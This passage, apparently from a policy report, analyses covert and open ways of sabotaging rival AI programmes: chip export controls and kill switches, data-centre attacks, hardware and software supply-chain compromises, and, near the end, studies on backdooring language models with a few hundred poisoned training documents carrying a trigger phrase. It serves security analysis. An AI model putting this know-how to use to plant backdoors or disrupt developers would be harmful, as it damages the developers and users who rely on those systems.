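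The rule can be described as "long-arm jurisdiction", which means applying one's own law to conduct abroad, because it can bind a foreign data-centre operator that had no part in importing the chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can even apply to chips already installed, if the operator starts using them for restricted customers.

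The US replies that the controls protect its security and leave most trade alone. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security described its targets as advanced chips "critical for military advantage". According to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*, the bureau defended the November rule by saying that it wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes but not for uses that threaten national security. The rule exempts computing that serves only commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

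The military argument is serious, since the same chips can train a shopping assistant or a targeting system and the seller can't easily tell which. But it doesn't fully explain the controls, because one stated purpose of the January conditions is to ensure that the buyer's country does not exceed the United States in advanced computing capability or supply. China is right to call that aim containment.

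Beijing defends its own export controls in much the same terms as Washington. Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) reports that Beijing cited national security and its Export Control Law when it tightened controls on drone parts for the United States in August 2026. In October 2025 it said that its mineral controls were not a ban, that it would approve applications that met the requirements, and that it had given notice through bilateral channels (Головне в Україні's *Китай закликає США відмовитися від тарифних погроз і повернутися до переговорів* relays the statement from Bloomberg). Both governments treat publication and licensing as part of what makes a control defensible. China's objection to the US controls may still be correct. If so, the controls are a wrong done openly, and calling them sabotage would obscure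 what is wrong with them.

### Location checks and kill switches

Smugglers often import AI chips legally into a third country through a shell company, relabel them and send them on to China, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Chip Security Act is meant to make this harder by letting exporters check where their chips are.

One method uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The reply time t sets an upper limit on the distance d:

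d ≤ v × t / 2

Here v is the signal's speed, at most about 200,000 kilometres per second in optical fibre. Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply to a Malaysian server. A reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip has been moved, because congestion can also delay replies from a chip that is where it should be.

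The bill has become more flexible over time. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the chips themselves. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would also have accepted on-site audits and certificates from American companies. The version that a House committee approved 42–0 in March 2026 did not force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland describes the version now heading for the defence bill as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

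Remote disabling is more contentious. Supporters quote a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*). Critics reply that the bill would also have officials assess whether chips need further mechanisms, including ones that reduce performance or shut a chip down (Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*). The two claims are compatible because a law can order a study of whether to require kill switches later without requiring them now.

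A location check that the seller discloses is part of open denial, because the buyer knows about it and the chip runs at full speed. Nvidia has just announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chip locations for US audits. This tracking is also disclosed, at least to the companies that install the software.

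Using a disclosed kill switch would also be open denial, though an alarming kind, as long as whoever controlled it announced each use. But the buyer would own hardware that an outsider could slow down at will. A small unannounced slowdown would look like an ordinary fault, and it would be covert even though the switch had been disclosed.

### The H20 dispute

Chinese regulators suspected that Nvidia had already built something like this into the H20, a less powerful accelerator it designed for China to comply with US limits. Washington blocked the chip's sale in April 2025 but relented in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. It cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking, along with unnamed American experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown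 technology was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor allowing remote control, and soon afterwards said that they had no kill switches or spyware either.

The regulator published no technical evidence. A proposal in Congress to add tracking to future chips isn't evidence of what Nvidia had put in the H20, and if anything it suggests that lawmakers thought the feature was missing. China also had a commercial reason to make its developers wary of American chips. Nvidia's denial doesn't settle the matter, because the company would lose a huge market by admitting to a backdoor, and a buyer can't inspect the circuits and firmware well enough to check. On the public evidence, the accusation that the H20 contains a backdoor is unproven. If someone found an undisclosed shutdown function meant for use against Chinese developers, it would count as covert sabotage from the moment of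 delivery, because the buyers would not have received the chip they paid for.

### Trackers in server shipments

Reuters reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips, sometimes in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. The authorities chose shipments that they thought smugglers might divert to China.

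The tracking devices are secret and serve a policy meant to slow Chinese AI, so this case looks closer to sabotage than the Chip Security Act does. But a tracker only reports a location. It does not change the servers' speed or results, so a Chinese developer that receives them can train its model as planned, at least until prosecutors act on what they learn. The agents are using covert surveillance to enforce a public rule, and anyone charged can contest the evidence in court.

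The practice still gives buyers a reason to distrust their hardware. An agent who can open a server to add a tracker could also add something that damages it, and the buyer cannot know whether the agent did so. Each tracker that a reseller finds makes later accusations of hardware tampering easier to believe.

### Unwritten pressure and slow spare parts

Some controls never appear in a public register. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells that company alone that it needs a licence for a particular product or customer. The November rule adds a new power of this kind, according to WilmerHale. In April 2025 the US government used an individual notice to stop Nvidia's H20 sales, and the public learned of it when Nvidia warned its investors. Such a letter stays secret only if its recipient keeps quiet. It also has a legal basis, and the recipient knows whom to challenge.

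Officials may also ask a supplier informally, without sending a letter. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that ASML had cancelled some shipments to China at the US government's request, weeks before the relevant restrictions took effect. Whether complying with such a request is covert sabotage depends on what the supplier owes the customer and what it tells them. A supplier with no contract may refuse to sell for any reason, so if it refuses because an official privately asked it to, the reason is hidden but the customer loses nothing it was owed. If the supplier breaks a contract and says openly that its government objects, that is open denial, and the customer may have a claim for damages. It is covert sabotage if the supplier breaks the contract to delay the customer's AI programme and invents a production problem to explain it.

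Spare parts are a good way to do this, because small delays add up. The share of time a machine is available is

A = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

A cooling unit that runs for 90 days between failures and takes 2 days to repair is available 97.8 per cent of the time. If replacement parts take 8 days longer to arrive, availability falls to 90 per cent, even though the supplier has refused no orders and every part has arrived in working order.

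Licensing can cause the same delay openly. Under the current text of the Match Act, companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China. China's mineral licences give officials similar discretion, and Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) predicted that approvals would be slow at times even after Beijing suspended the ban. A customer waiting for a licence at least knows which office is handling the application. But if officials promise normal processing while deliberately leaving applications unread, they are using the published procedure to conceal the real policy. Proving that would take internal messages, or a pattern in which AI customers wait much longer than similar customers in other industries.

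### What international law prohibits

International law mainly binds states, while a company acting on its own answers to national law. Suppose a state's cyber agency, working from its own territory, breaks into a data centre abroad and secretly slows a private company's training run by 5 per cent. A run that should take 65 days now takes 68.4 (65 / 0.95), but nothing breaks and every result is correct. Lawyers would disagree about whether this is illegal.

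Sovereignty gives a state exclusive authority over its own territory, so another state's agents may not enter and tamper with machines there. States disagree about whether a similar rule applies when the agents work remotely. The British government has held since 2018 that sovereignty is a principle behind other rules, but not a separate rule that applies to cyber operations. France treats it as a binding rule and takes a broad view of what violates it. Under the African Union's 2024 common position, any unauthorised access by a state to systems on another's territory is unlawful. Germany accepts the rule but excludes negligible effects.

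The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by an international group of legal experts, also treats sovereignty as a rule. The experts agreed that causing physical damage remotely can violate it, but reached no consensus on operations that leave the equipment working, such as the 5 per cent slowdown. The slowdown is unlawful under the African Union's view and probably under France's. It may be too minor under Germany's, and it does not breach this rule under Britain's. The case that it is unlawful would be stronger if the run belonged to a defence ministry, because the manual also prohibits interference with inherently governmental functions, even when nothing is damaged.

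No state disputes the rule of non-intervention. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice explained that intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion on matters that a state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. The court also found that the US trade embargo on Nicaragua did not breach the rule, which helps the United States answer the charge that its chip controls are unlawful coercion.

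The slowdown is hard to fit under this rule because its victim feels no pressure. Coercion usually means pushing a government to choose differently, and a government that believes its country's training run is just slow has no reason to change policy. On a wider reading, coercion includes taking away a state's control over matters it is entitled to decide. That reading might cover an operation that crippled a national AI programme, but a 3.4-day delay to one company's run is probably too small.

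The United Nations Charter prohibits the threat or use of force between states. Under the usual test, a cyber operation counts as force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. Stuxnet, which physically destroyed centrifuges, is the most commonly cited candidate. The slowdown injures nobody and damages nothing, so it falls well below the threshold. Some governments, including France, do not rule out that an operation without physical effects could qualify, but they have in mind consequences far more serious than a delayed model.

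Diplomats use the word **countermeasures** for almost any retaliation, including the steps that China threatened in November. In law, a countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take in response to another state's earlier breach. The UN International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001. The response must target the state responsible, aim to make it comply with its obligations, be proportionate to the injury, be reversible where possible, involve no force, and end when the breach ends. The injured state must normally first call on the other to stop and give notice, but it can act at once if its rights are in urgent danger.

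The attacker could defend the slowdown as a countermeasure, for instance against the theft of its own model weights. It would first have to show that the theft broke international law, which is uncertain because no general rule clearly prohibits espionage. Secrecy would also be a problem, because a slowdown that the other side never notices can't persuade it to comply, even if, as Britain and some other states hold, there is no absolute duty to give notice of cyber countermeasures.

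If the victim state retaliates with an act that would normally be unlawful and has blamed the wrong state, it commits a breach itself. It can avoid that risk by choosing retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful response such as expelling diplomats.

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules require members to publish their trade regulations and generally prohibit export restrictions other than duties and taxes. Export controls therefore depend on the security exception in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. It lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including supply to a military establishment and an emergency in international relations. The United States holds that each member decides for itself when the exception applies. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel ruled instead that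 panels can review whether an emergency exists and whether the member invoked the exception in good faith. China brought a WTO complaint against the US chip controls in December 2022.

The exception in Article XXI does not excuse the slowdown, because it covers only breaches of the trade agreement, and breaking into a data centre is not a trade restriction. If the state had slowed the chips before export and shipped them as normal, it might try to invoke the exception, but it would then have to admit to slowing them.

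## Denying a rival computing power

A saboteur can deny a rival computing power by stopping its chips, preventing their delivery, or cutting off customers' access to chips that still work. The developer usually finds out within minutes, or on the day a delivery fails to turn up, so the saboteur can rarely hide the loss and has to hide what caused it or who was responsible. By contrast, a developer may never notice that a saboteur has slowed a training run by 5 per cent, because the run continues.

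### Power, cooling and scarce parts

Thousands of accelerators at a large site depend on the same substation and cooling plant. If either fails and the backup can't carry the load, the chips have to shut down. The shutdown is obvious, but its cause is less so, because transformers and pumps also break on their own. Destroying one by force leaves debris for investigators, while an intruder in the computers that control power and cooling may leave only a machine that seems to have failed by itself. Such intrusions leave less evidence of who acted, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, though the article cites no case at an AI data centre.

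Insiders can sabotage a data centre more easily than outsiders, since a technician with a badge has a reason to be near the equipment. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists damage by insiders among the main physical threats to AI data centres. It also cites a survey in which 61 per cent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to American data centres, up from 40 per cent in 2024. The survey measures concern, which may have little to do with the number of attacks.

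A rival state that burned down a substation could let activists take the blame, because it would be only one of the suspects even if the fire were obviously arson. The Soufan Center (2026), which monitors extremism, found growing hostility to AI online, and the threat it identified most often was physical sabotage of data centres.

How long the outage lasts depends mostly on whether the operator has spare parts. Installing a replacement kept on site may take a couple of weeks, but an operator that has to order a large transformer must wait behind earlier orders.

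### The Gladstone report

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of how little such an attack could cost. Jeremie and Edouard Harris work at Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security. They spent a year on the work and interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and data-centre executives. In November 2024 they also toured a data centre that housed AI clusters, accompanied by former operators who looked for weaknesses.

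Their headline claim combines two spoken estimates. One operator said a strike could destroy a key component "for under 20k" if the attacker had the necessary parts. When the brothers asked the site's security lead how long recovery would take, he answered, "A year? Six months at least." They concluded that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for more than six months. TIME reported the claim as $20,000 for an outage of six months to a year.

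The public version blacks out the component and the method. This is a sensible precaution, but outsiders can't check whether the component is exposed, whether it has a backup, or whether other sites share the weakness. The recovery time is the weaker part of the claim, because a company with $2 billion of idle equipment could outbid other buyers for a replacement part or take one from a site still under construction. Harris and Harris accept that special government powers could also shorten the wait considerably. They think fixing the weakness would cost only a few hundred thousand dollars, so some operators may have fixed it since.

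TIME also relates two incidents that the brothers heard about from national security officials and data-centre operators. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a top American technology company's AI data centre. In the other, attackers targeted a specific component at a similar site and would have shut the site down for months if they had succeeded. TIME doesn't name the company, date or suspect in either case, and the legible parts of the public report don't describe the incidents. The first incident was theft, while the second could be attempted covert sabotage, but only if a rival was behind it. Nobody has publicly said who was responsible.

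IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* shares the general worry, saying that AI data centers are likely tempting targets for China and Russia. But that is a judgement about motive and doesn't support the $20,000 figure. The figure is best read as one experienced person's opinion about one site, and it appears in a report that argues for much closer government involvement in AI security.

Harris and Harris want data centres secure enough that an attacker can't stay anonymous, so that the victim's government can credibly threaten to retaliate. They don't think anyone can build an impenetrable one.

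### Late replacements and diverted chips

A supplier can prolong an outage it did not cause. Suppose a transformer fails by accident and a replacement normally takes six months, but the manufacturer quietly stretches this to nine. The developer knows about the outage and why the transformer failed, but not that a third of the downtime is deliberate.

Chinese companies make many of the generators, transformers and other parts that American data centres need, and some parts have no other source. Harris and Harris predict that delivery times will "lengthen mysteriously" as China diverts parts to its own sites, and that buyers will blame high demand or shipping trouble. The prediction is plausible but hard to test, because a construction boom also lengthens delivery times. Even a proven diversion would be covert sabotage only if the manufacturer broke a contract and lied about the reason.

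Chip orders work the same way. When accelerators are scarce, the seller decides whose order ships first, and customers can't see the queue. A developer whose order goes to someone else notices at once, because its data hall has power and cooling but no chips. If a published export control had blocked the order, the developer would know why. But the seller can blame a shortage of advanced packaging, which the buyer will probably believe because packaging is a real bottleneck.

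A developer can also lose computing power when a data centre opens late. Former counterintelligence and special operations personnel told Harris and Harris that Chinese entities fund American environmental groups, through intermediaries, to delay data-centre projects with lawsuits. Harris and Harris identify no lawsuit of this kind, but say the groups generally don't know where the money comes from. Clancy and Naugle expect adversaries to amplify local anger at data centres and at the power and water projects that serve them. In such cases the delay and its immediate cause are public, and only the sponsor is hidden. Secretly backing opposition is hard to call sabotage unless the sponsor pays for false evidence, because no developer is entitled to build without facing lawsuits or protests.

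### What an outage costs

The share of a year's computing power that a developer loses is

L = s × m / 12

where s is the affected site's share of the developer's total and m is the number of months it is out of action. If a developer has ten equal sites and loses one for six months, it loses 0.10 × 6/12, or 5 per cent. The table varies both numbers.

| Equal sites | One site out for 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
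|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 5% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 2.5% | 5% |

Halving the number of sites does as much harm as doubling the repair time. If a spare part cuts the repair from six months to two weeks, the ten-site developer loses about 0.4 per cent instead of 5. The formula also covers late chips. If a tenth of a developer's planned computing power arrives three months late, the developer loses 2.5 per cent of the year's total.

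These are averages, and a large training run may sit entirely at one site. If that site goes down and another is big enough, engineers can push less urgent work aside and restart the run there from a checkpoint stored elsewhere, perhaps losing days. If no other site is big enough, the developer loses the same 5 per cent of its computing power, but the run may have to wait the full six months, delaying its next model by as long.

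Harris and Harris point out that an attacker could knock out a secure site to push the developer into a less secure one, where the model is easier to steal. They also describe the reverse order, in which China steals a nearly finished model and then sabotages the developer's site while Chinese companies finish the model. Some of the security specialists they interviewed, including former NSA officers, consider this second sequence the most likely outcome if nothing changes, but nobody has shown that it has happened.

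### The strikes in the Gulf

Iran openly denied others computing power on 1 March 2026, when its drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates after US and Israeli strikes on Iran. A drone also came down near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

Cloud companies divide a region into availability zones, groups of data centres separate enough that customers' services can keep running if one zone fails. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes disruption to banking and payments.

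The cause was slightly unclear to the public at first. According to Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War*, AWS initially said only that "objects" had hit a site and caused "sparks and fire". AWS confirmed the direct hits late the next day, and Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon.

The strikes prove that cheap drones can shut down large data centres. The Gladstone report could only assert this about its own method, which it kept secret. The strikes are much weaker evidence about rivalry over AI, because the sites ran ordinary cloud services and no public evidence shows that Iran meant to delay anyone's model. Iran's later threats were more relevant to that rivalry. About a month afterwards, Clancy and Naugle report, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Meta and Nvidia among possible targets. It then threatened to destroy the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates, but didn't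 carry out the threat. Iran was trying to intimidate, so it needed everyone to know who was responsible.

### The flood against DeepSeek

In January 2025, unidentified attackers targeted the Chinese developer DeepSeek with a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines send traffic to a service until real users can't get through. This kind of attack doesn't damage the accelerators that run the service. DeepSeek had already trained its R1 model, so it mainly lost customers and staff time.

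*The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025), by the Chinese security company NSFOCUS, gives the most detailed timeline of the attacks on DeepSeek. NSFOCUS recorded a first wave against the chat service on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, and a second on 25 January. Three waves hit the API between 25 and 27 January. When DeepSeek moved its services to a new network address on 28 January, the attackers followed within hours. NSFOCUS inferred that a professional team was responsible but did not identify it.

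DeepSeek said on 27 January that it was facing "large-scale malicious attacks" and limited new registrations. The disruption lasted several days, according to TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks*, but the attack waves that NSFOCUS timed add up to only about five hours. Other attacks could account for some of the remaining disruption, and so could a rush of genuine new users, which can also overload a service.

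Network addresses don't reveal who ordered the attack. NSFOCUS traced 20 per cent of the attacking infrastructure to the United States, 17 per cent to Britain and 9 per cent to Australia. Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025) reports that XLab, another Chinese security group, found sources in the United States, Singapore, the Netherlands, Germany and China itself. These are the countries where the attackers found machines to misuse. Many of the waves NSFOCUS saw were reflection attacks, which make other people's servers send their replies to the victim, so the victim sees the servers' addresses and not the attacker's.

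The software doesn't reveal who was behind the attacks either. XLab found that two botnets, networks of hijacked devices, had joined the attacks on DeepSeek by the end of January. It called them "professional hitmen" because they take orders from customers (Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times*). Both botnets, RapperBot and HailBot, descend from Mirai, whose source code leaked years ago, according to Antiy's *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks on Deepseek* (2025). In March, XLab linked RapperBot to an attack on Elon Musk's platform X (Global Times' *Musk’s X outage linked to same botnet that targeted DeepSeek*). Two separate clients renting the same botnet is at least as likely an explanation as one client with a grudge against both companies.

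In August 2025 U.S. prosecutors charged an Oregon man, Ethan Foltz, with running RapperBot (U.S. Department of Justice, *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*). They allege that he rented it to customers who attacked victims in more than 80 countries. The department didn't name the victims (CBS News, *Oregon man accused of operating powerful "Rapper Bot" blamed for massive cyberattacks*), and KrebsOnSecurity (2025) describes the customers as online extortionists. Even a conviction would establish only who ran the botnet. Identifying any client who ordered attacks on DeepSeek would take something like payment records or messages, and none are public.

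Field Effect's *New Chinese AI platform DeepSeek attacked shortly after launch* (2025) reports that some researchers suspected a competitor because nobody claimed responsibility for the attack. That is weak reasoning, since an extortionist or a vandal may also keep quiet. The public evidence doesn't show that a competitor paid for the attack, but if one did so to hold DeepSeek back, it was covert sabotage.

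### How much can stay hidden

Delaying a hardware delivery is the easiest way to covertly deny a rival computing power, because it leaves no break-in or wreckage to investigate and the true reason may appear only in the supplier's internal messages. A flood of network traffic is plainly an attack once engineers examine it, so the attacker can at best stay anonymous. Damage to power or cooling can pass for an accident if it doesn't happen too often.

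Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 5 per cent chance per year of a six-month outage from ordinary causes. A developer with ten equal sites then has a 40 per cent chance of at least one such outage a year (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so a single act of sabotage wouldn't stand out. The chance of three or more is about 1 per cent, and three in one year would set off a serious investigation. An attacker who wants the sabotage to look accidental can therefore deprive this developer of 5 per cent of its computing power for the year, and perhaps 10, but probably not 15. If the developer has only two equal sites, an ordinary outage still happens about one year in ten, and the developer would lose 25 per cent from a single believable accident.

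## Interfering with chips, software and training data

Developers get chips, software and training data from suppliers and public sources, and a saboteur can alter any of them on the way. The altered product still seems to work, so the damage may last for months before anyone looks for it. This kind of sabotage is hard to aim at a single developer, because most suppliers serve many customers, some of whom may be on the saboteur's own side.

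### Hardware

An attacker can target a hardware attack more narrowly by altering chips later, because early changes spread to every copy of a chip, while late ones can be limited to a single order.

| Stage | Access the attacker needs | Precision | Who else suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit design | An insider at the chip designer, or at a firm that licenses circuit blocks to it | Low | Every buyer of that chip |
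| Manufacture | Control over part of the foundry's process | Low, a production batch at best | Every buyer of that batch |
| Firmware | The maker's help, its signing key or an unpatched flaw | High, since an update can go to one customer | Few, if the attacker limits the update |
| Boards and other components | A contractor, warehouse or courier | High, one shipment | Anyone who gets a misdirected box |

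A hostile change to a circuit can be tiny. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker and colleagues (2013) changed the electrical properties of some transistors in a random-number generator modelled on one of Intel's, without adding any new transistors. The generator still passed its built-in tests, but anyone who knew about the change could predict its output. A year later, another team showed that an electron microscope could reveal changes of this kind. The experiment was about breaking encryption, so it provides little evidence about whether such a small change could slow a training run.

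Electrical tests rarely find such changes because they cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. There are 2⁶⁴ ways to pair two 32-bit numbers, so testing them all at a billion multiplications a second would take about 585 years. A circuit that gives wrong answers for only a few pairs would almost certainly pass.

The alternative is to photograph the circuit. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner and colleagues (2023) imaged four chips with an electron microscope, compared them with altered design files, and found 37 of the 40 differences. But their most advanced chip used a 28-nanometre process, several generations behind a current accelerator. The method also ruins the chip and requires the design files, which a chip's buyer doesn't have.

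Destroying a few chips to inspect them works best for detecting changes to the design, because every copy contains those changes. If someone has altered only 1 per cent of the chips in a delivery, an inspector who destroys 100 at random has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of picking at least one altered chip, and must then recognise the alteration.

Firmware is easier to change than silicon, and an attacker can change it after delivery. Modern accelerators check the maker's cryptographic signature before they load new firmware, which stops most outsiders but not the maker itself. Servers also run other firmware, such as AMI's MegaRAC, which many server makers use to let operators control machines remotely. In 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a serious flaw in MegaRAC, and the US cyber agency CISA later confirmed that attackers were exploiting it. An attacker who gains this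 remote control can switch a server off or tamper with its firmware.

Tampering in transit is better documented than tampering at the foundry. Classified documents that journalists published in 2014 describe US agents intercepting shipments of network equipment, installing surveillance implants and sending the equipment on to the customer. (Bloomberg's 2018 story about spy chips on Supermicro server boards remains disputed.) An agent who opens crates by hand can reach only a few machines out of tens of thousands, but slowing those few can delay a training run if the other chips have to wait for them.

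Altering a chip's design is a poorly targeted form of sabotage unless the chip is made for one market. An altered Nvidia H20, for example, would have affected mainly Chinese developers. Help Net Security notes that Clancy and Naugle list compromised chip supply chains among the ways to weaken a rival's AI but leave them for later work. There is no public case of anyone altering an AI accelerator to slow a rival's programme.

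### Software packages

Recent cases are easier to find in software. On 24 March 2026 a group known as TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free package that lets developers send requests to many AI models through one interface. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the group had already compromised Trivy, an open-source security scanner that LiteLLM's maintainers used in their build process. Through Trivy it obtained the maintainer's credentials for PyPI, the public index of Python packages, which let it publish the malicious versions without breaking into any AI company.

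The first malicious version went up at 10:39 UTC and the second 13 minutes later. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that researchers at FutureSearch discovered the compromise at 11:48, when the malware crashed their system. The malware had a bug that made it start new processes endlessly, and Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* attributes the bug to a sloppy attacker. Security Affairs' *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* credits the discovery to another company, Endor Labs, so two teams may have found it independently.

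PyPI quarantined the package after about three hours. According to Snyk, developers download LiteLLM roughly 3.4 million times a day. At a steady rate, that is about 425,000 downloads in three hours. The number of victims was probably much lower, because many of those downloads would have been older versions.

According to Security Affairs, the malware stole passwords and cloud keys and installed a lasting backdoor. That is theft, and none of these accounts connects it to a rival AI developer. But a saboteur who obtained a developer's cloud keys this way might be able to shut down its machines or delete its checkpoints.

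TeamPCP seems to have taken whatever it could reach. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* reports that the group used the same approach against Trivy on 19 March and against tools from the security firm Checkmarx on 23 March. Malicious releases of a package called telnyx followed three days after the LiteLLM compromise, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026).

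The attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, took far longer. Someone using the name Jia Tan started contributing to the project in 2021, gradually won the trust of its overworked maintainer, and gained the right to publish releases. In early 2024 Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in March after noticing that logins to a test machine took about half a second too long. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but hardly any of the stable versions that companies run. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

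In both cases, the published package contained malicious code that was not in the public source code, so a developer who read only the source would have missed it. Both discoveries depended on luck, because the malicious code used too much computing power. A library that slightly corrupted a training run might leave no such sign.

Malicious software can spread widely but damage only chosen targets, because it can check what kind of machine it is running on. Stuxnet infected computers in many countries but damaged only equipment set up like Iran's centrifuges. A saboteur could in principle target one AI developer in the same way. But analysts who find the check learn who the intended target was, which narrows the list of suspects.

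### Poisoned training data

Anyone who can publish text on the web has some chance of getting it into a rival's training data without using stolen credentials. The most cited evidence that a little text can matter is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), in which Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights) each. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

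With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, but 100 documents were not enough. The team measured the effect with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens. In the successful attacks, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The team judged that text had noticeably broken down at a rise of 50.

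The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The attack worked equally well on both, although earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the examples used to fine-tune finished models. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when they increased the clean data a hundredfold.

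The attack was meant to leave the model working normally unless the trigger appeared, and in the fine-tuning experiments the poisoned models scored about as well on standard benchmarks as clean ones, so the result is not evidence of a general loss of capability. Help Net Security infers from it that contaminating a rival's training data is a low-cost method of sabotage. That may be true of planting a hidden fault that waits for a trigger, but the inference does not extend to making the whole model worse.

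A likely reason for the difference is that nothing else in the training data teaches the model what should follow a rare trigger phrase, so a few hundred examples are enough. Grammar, arithmetic and programming appear in billions of other documents, which outweigh the bad ones.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant and that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models. Souly's team did not test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, continued training on clean data weakened a similar backdoor.

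### How much poison general damage takes

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied the question that matters more for sabotage, which is how much worse a model gets on ordinary text. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters with and without poison and compared their perplexity on clean text. Each poisoned example was a chat in which the user's message contained a fixed trigger. The reply was either random characters or a French translation of the opening of an English document. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

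Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share of all training tokens, while C and the exponent a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. A larger a helps the victim, because the damage shrinks faster as ε gets smaller.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that poisoning 1 per cent of the tokens raises perplexity by 1 per cent. At the share that 250 documents represent for a 13-billion-parameter model, the rise would be 0.00016 per cent if a is 1, and about 0.013 per cent if a is 0.5. Engineers would not see either on a loss curve, and customers would not notice. (The calculation stretches the law far below the larger doses for which it was meant.)

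A trained model's weights are near a minimum, where the loss is almost flat. If poison shifts the weights by a distance proportional to ε, the loss should rise by roughly ε², so the exponent a should be 2. Halder and colleagues instead measured exponents that were not whole numbers. Their explanation is that models learn a lot from rare examples, and that learning more from rare examples also gives poison more influence.

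They worked this out exactly in a much simpler statistical model, in which a number q describes how common extreme examples are. With a fixed ratio of parameters to data, a is q/(q + 2). With ample data, a is 2 − 2/q. If q is 4, a is 0.67 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so cutting the poison to a tenth reduces the damage by a factor of about 5 or about 32, respectively. If language models behave similarly, small doses do least harm to developers with plenty of data. This is a guess, since the largest model in the experiments had only 1.3 billion parameters.

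### Getting text into the training data

Planting a document on the web doesn't guarantee that a model will learn from it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments posted on other people's web pages. They simulated the posting, to avoid harming real sites, and followed the comments through an openly published data-cleaning process:

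0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

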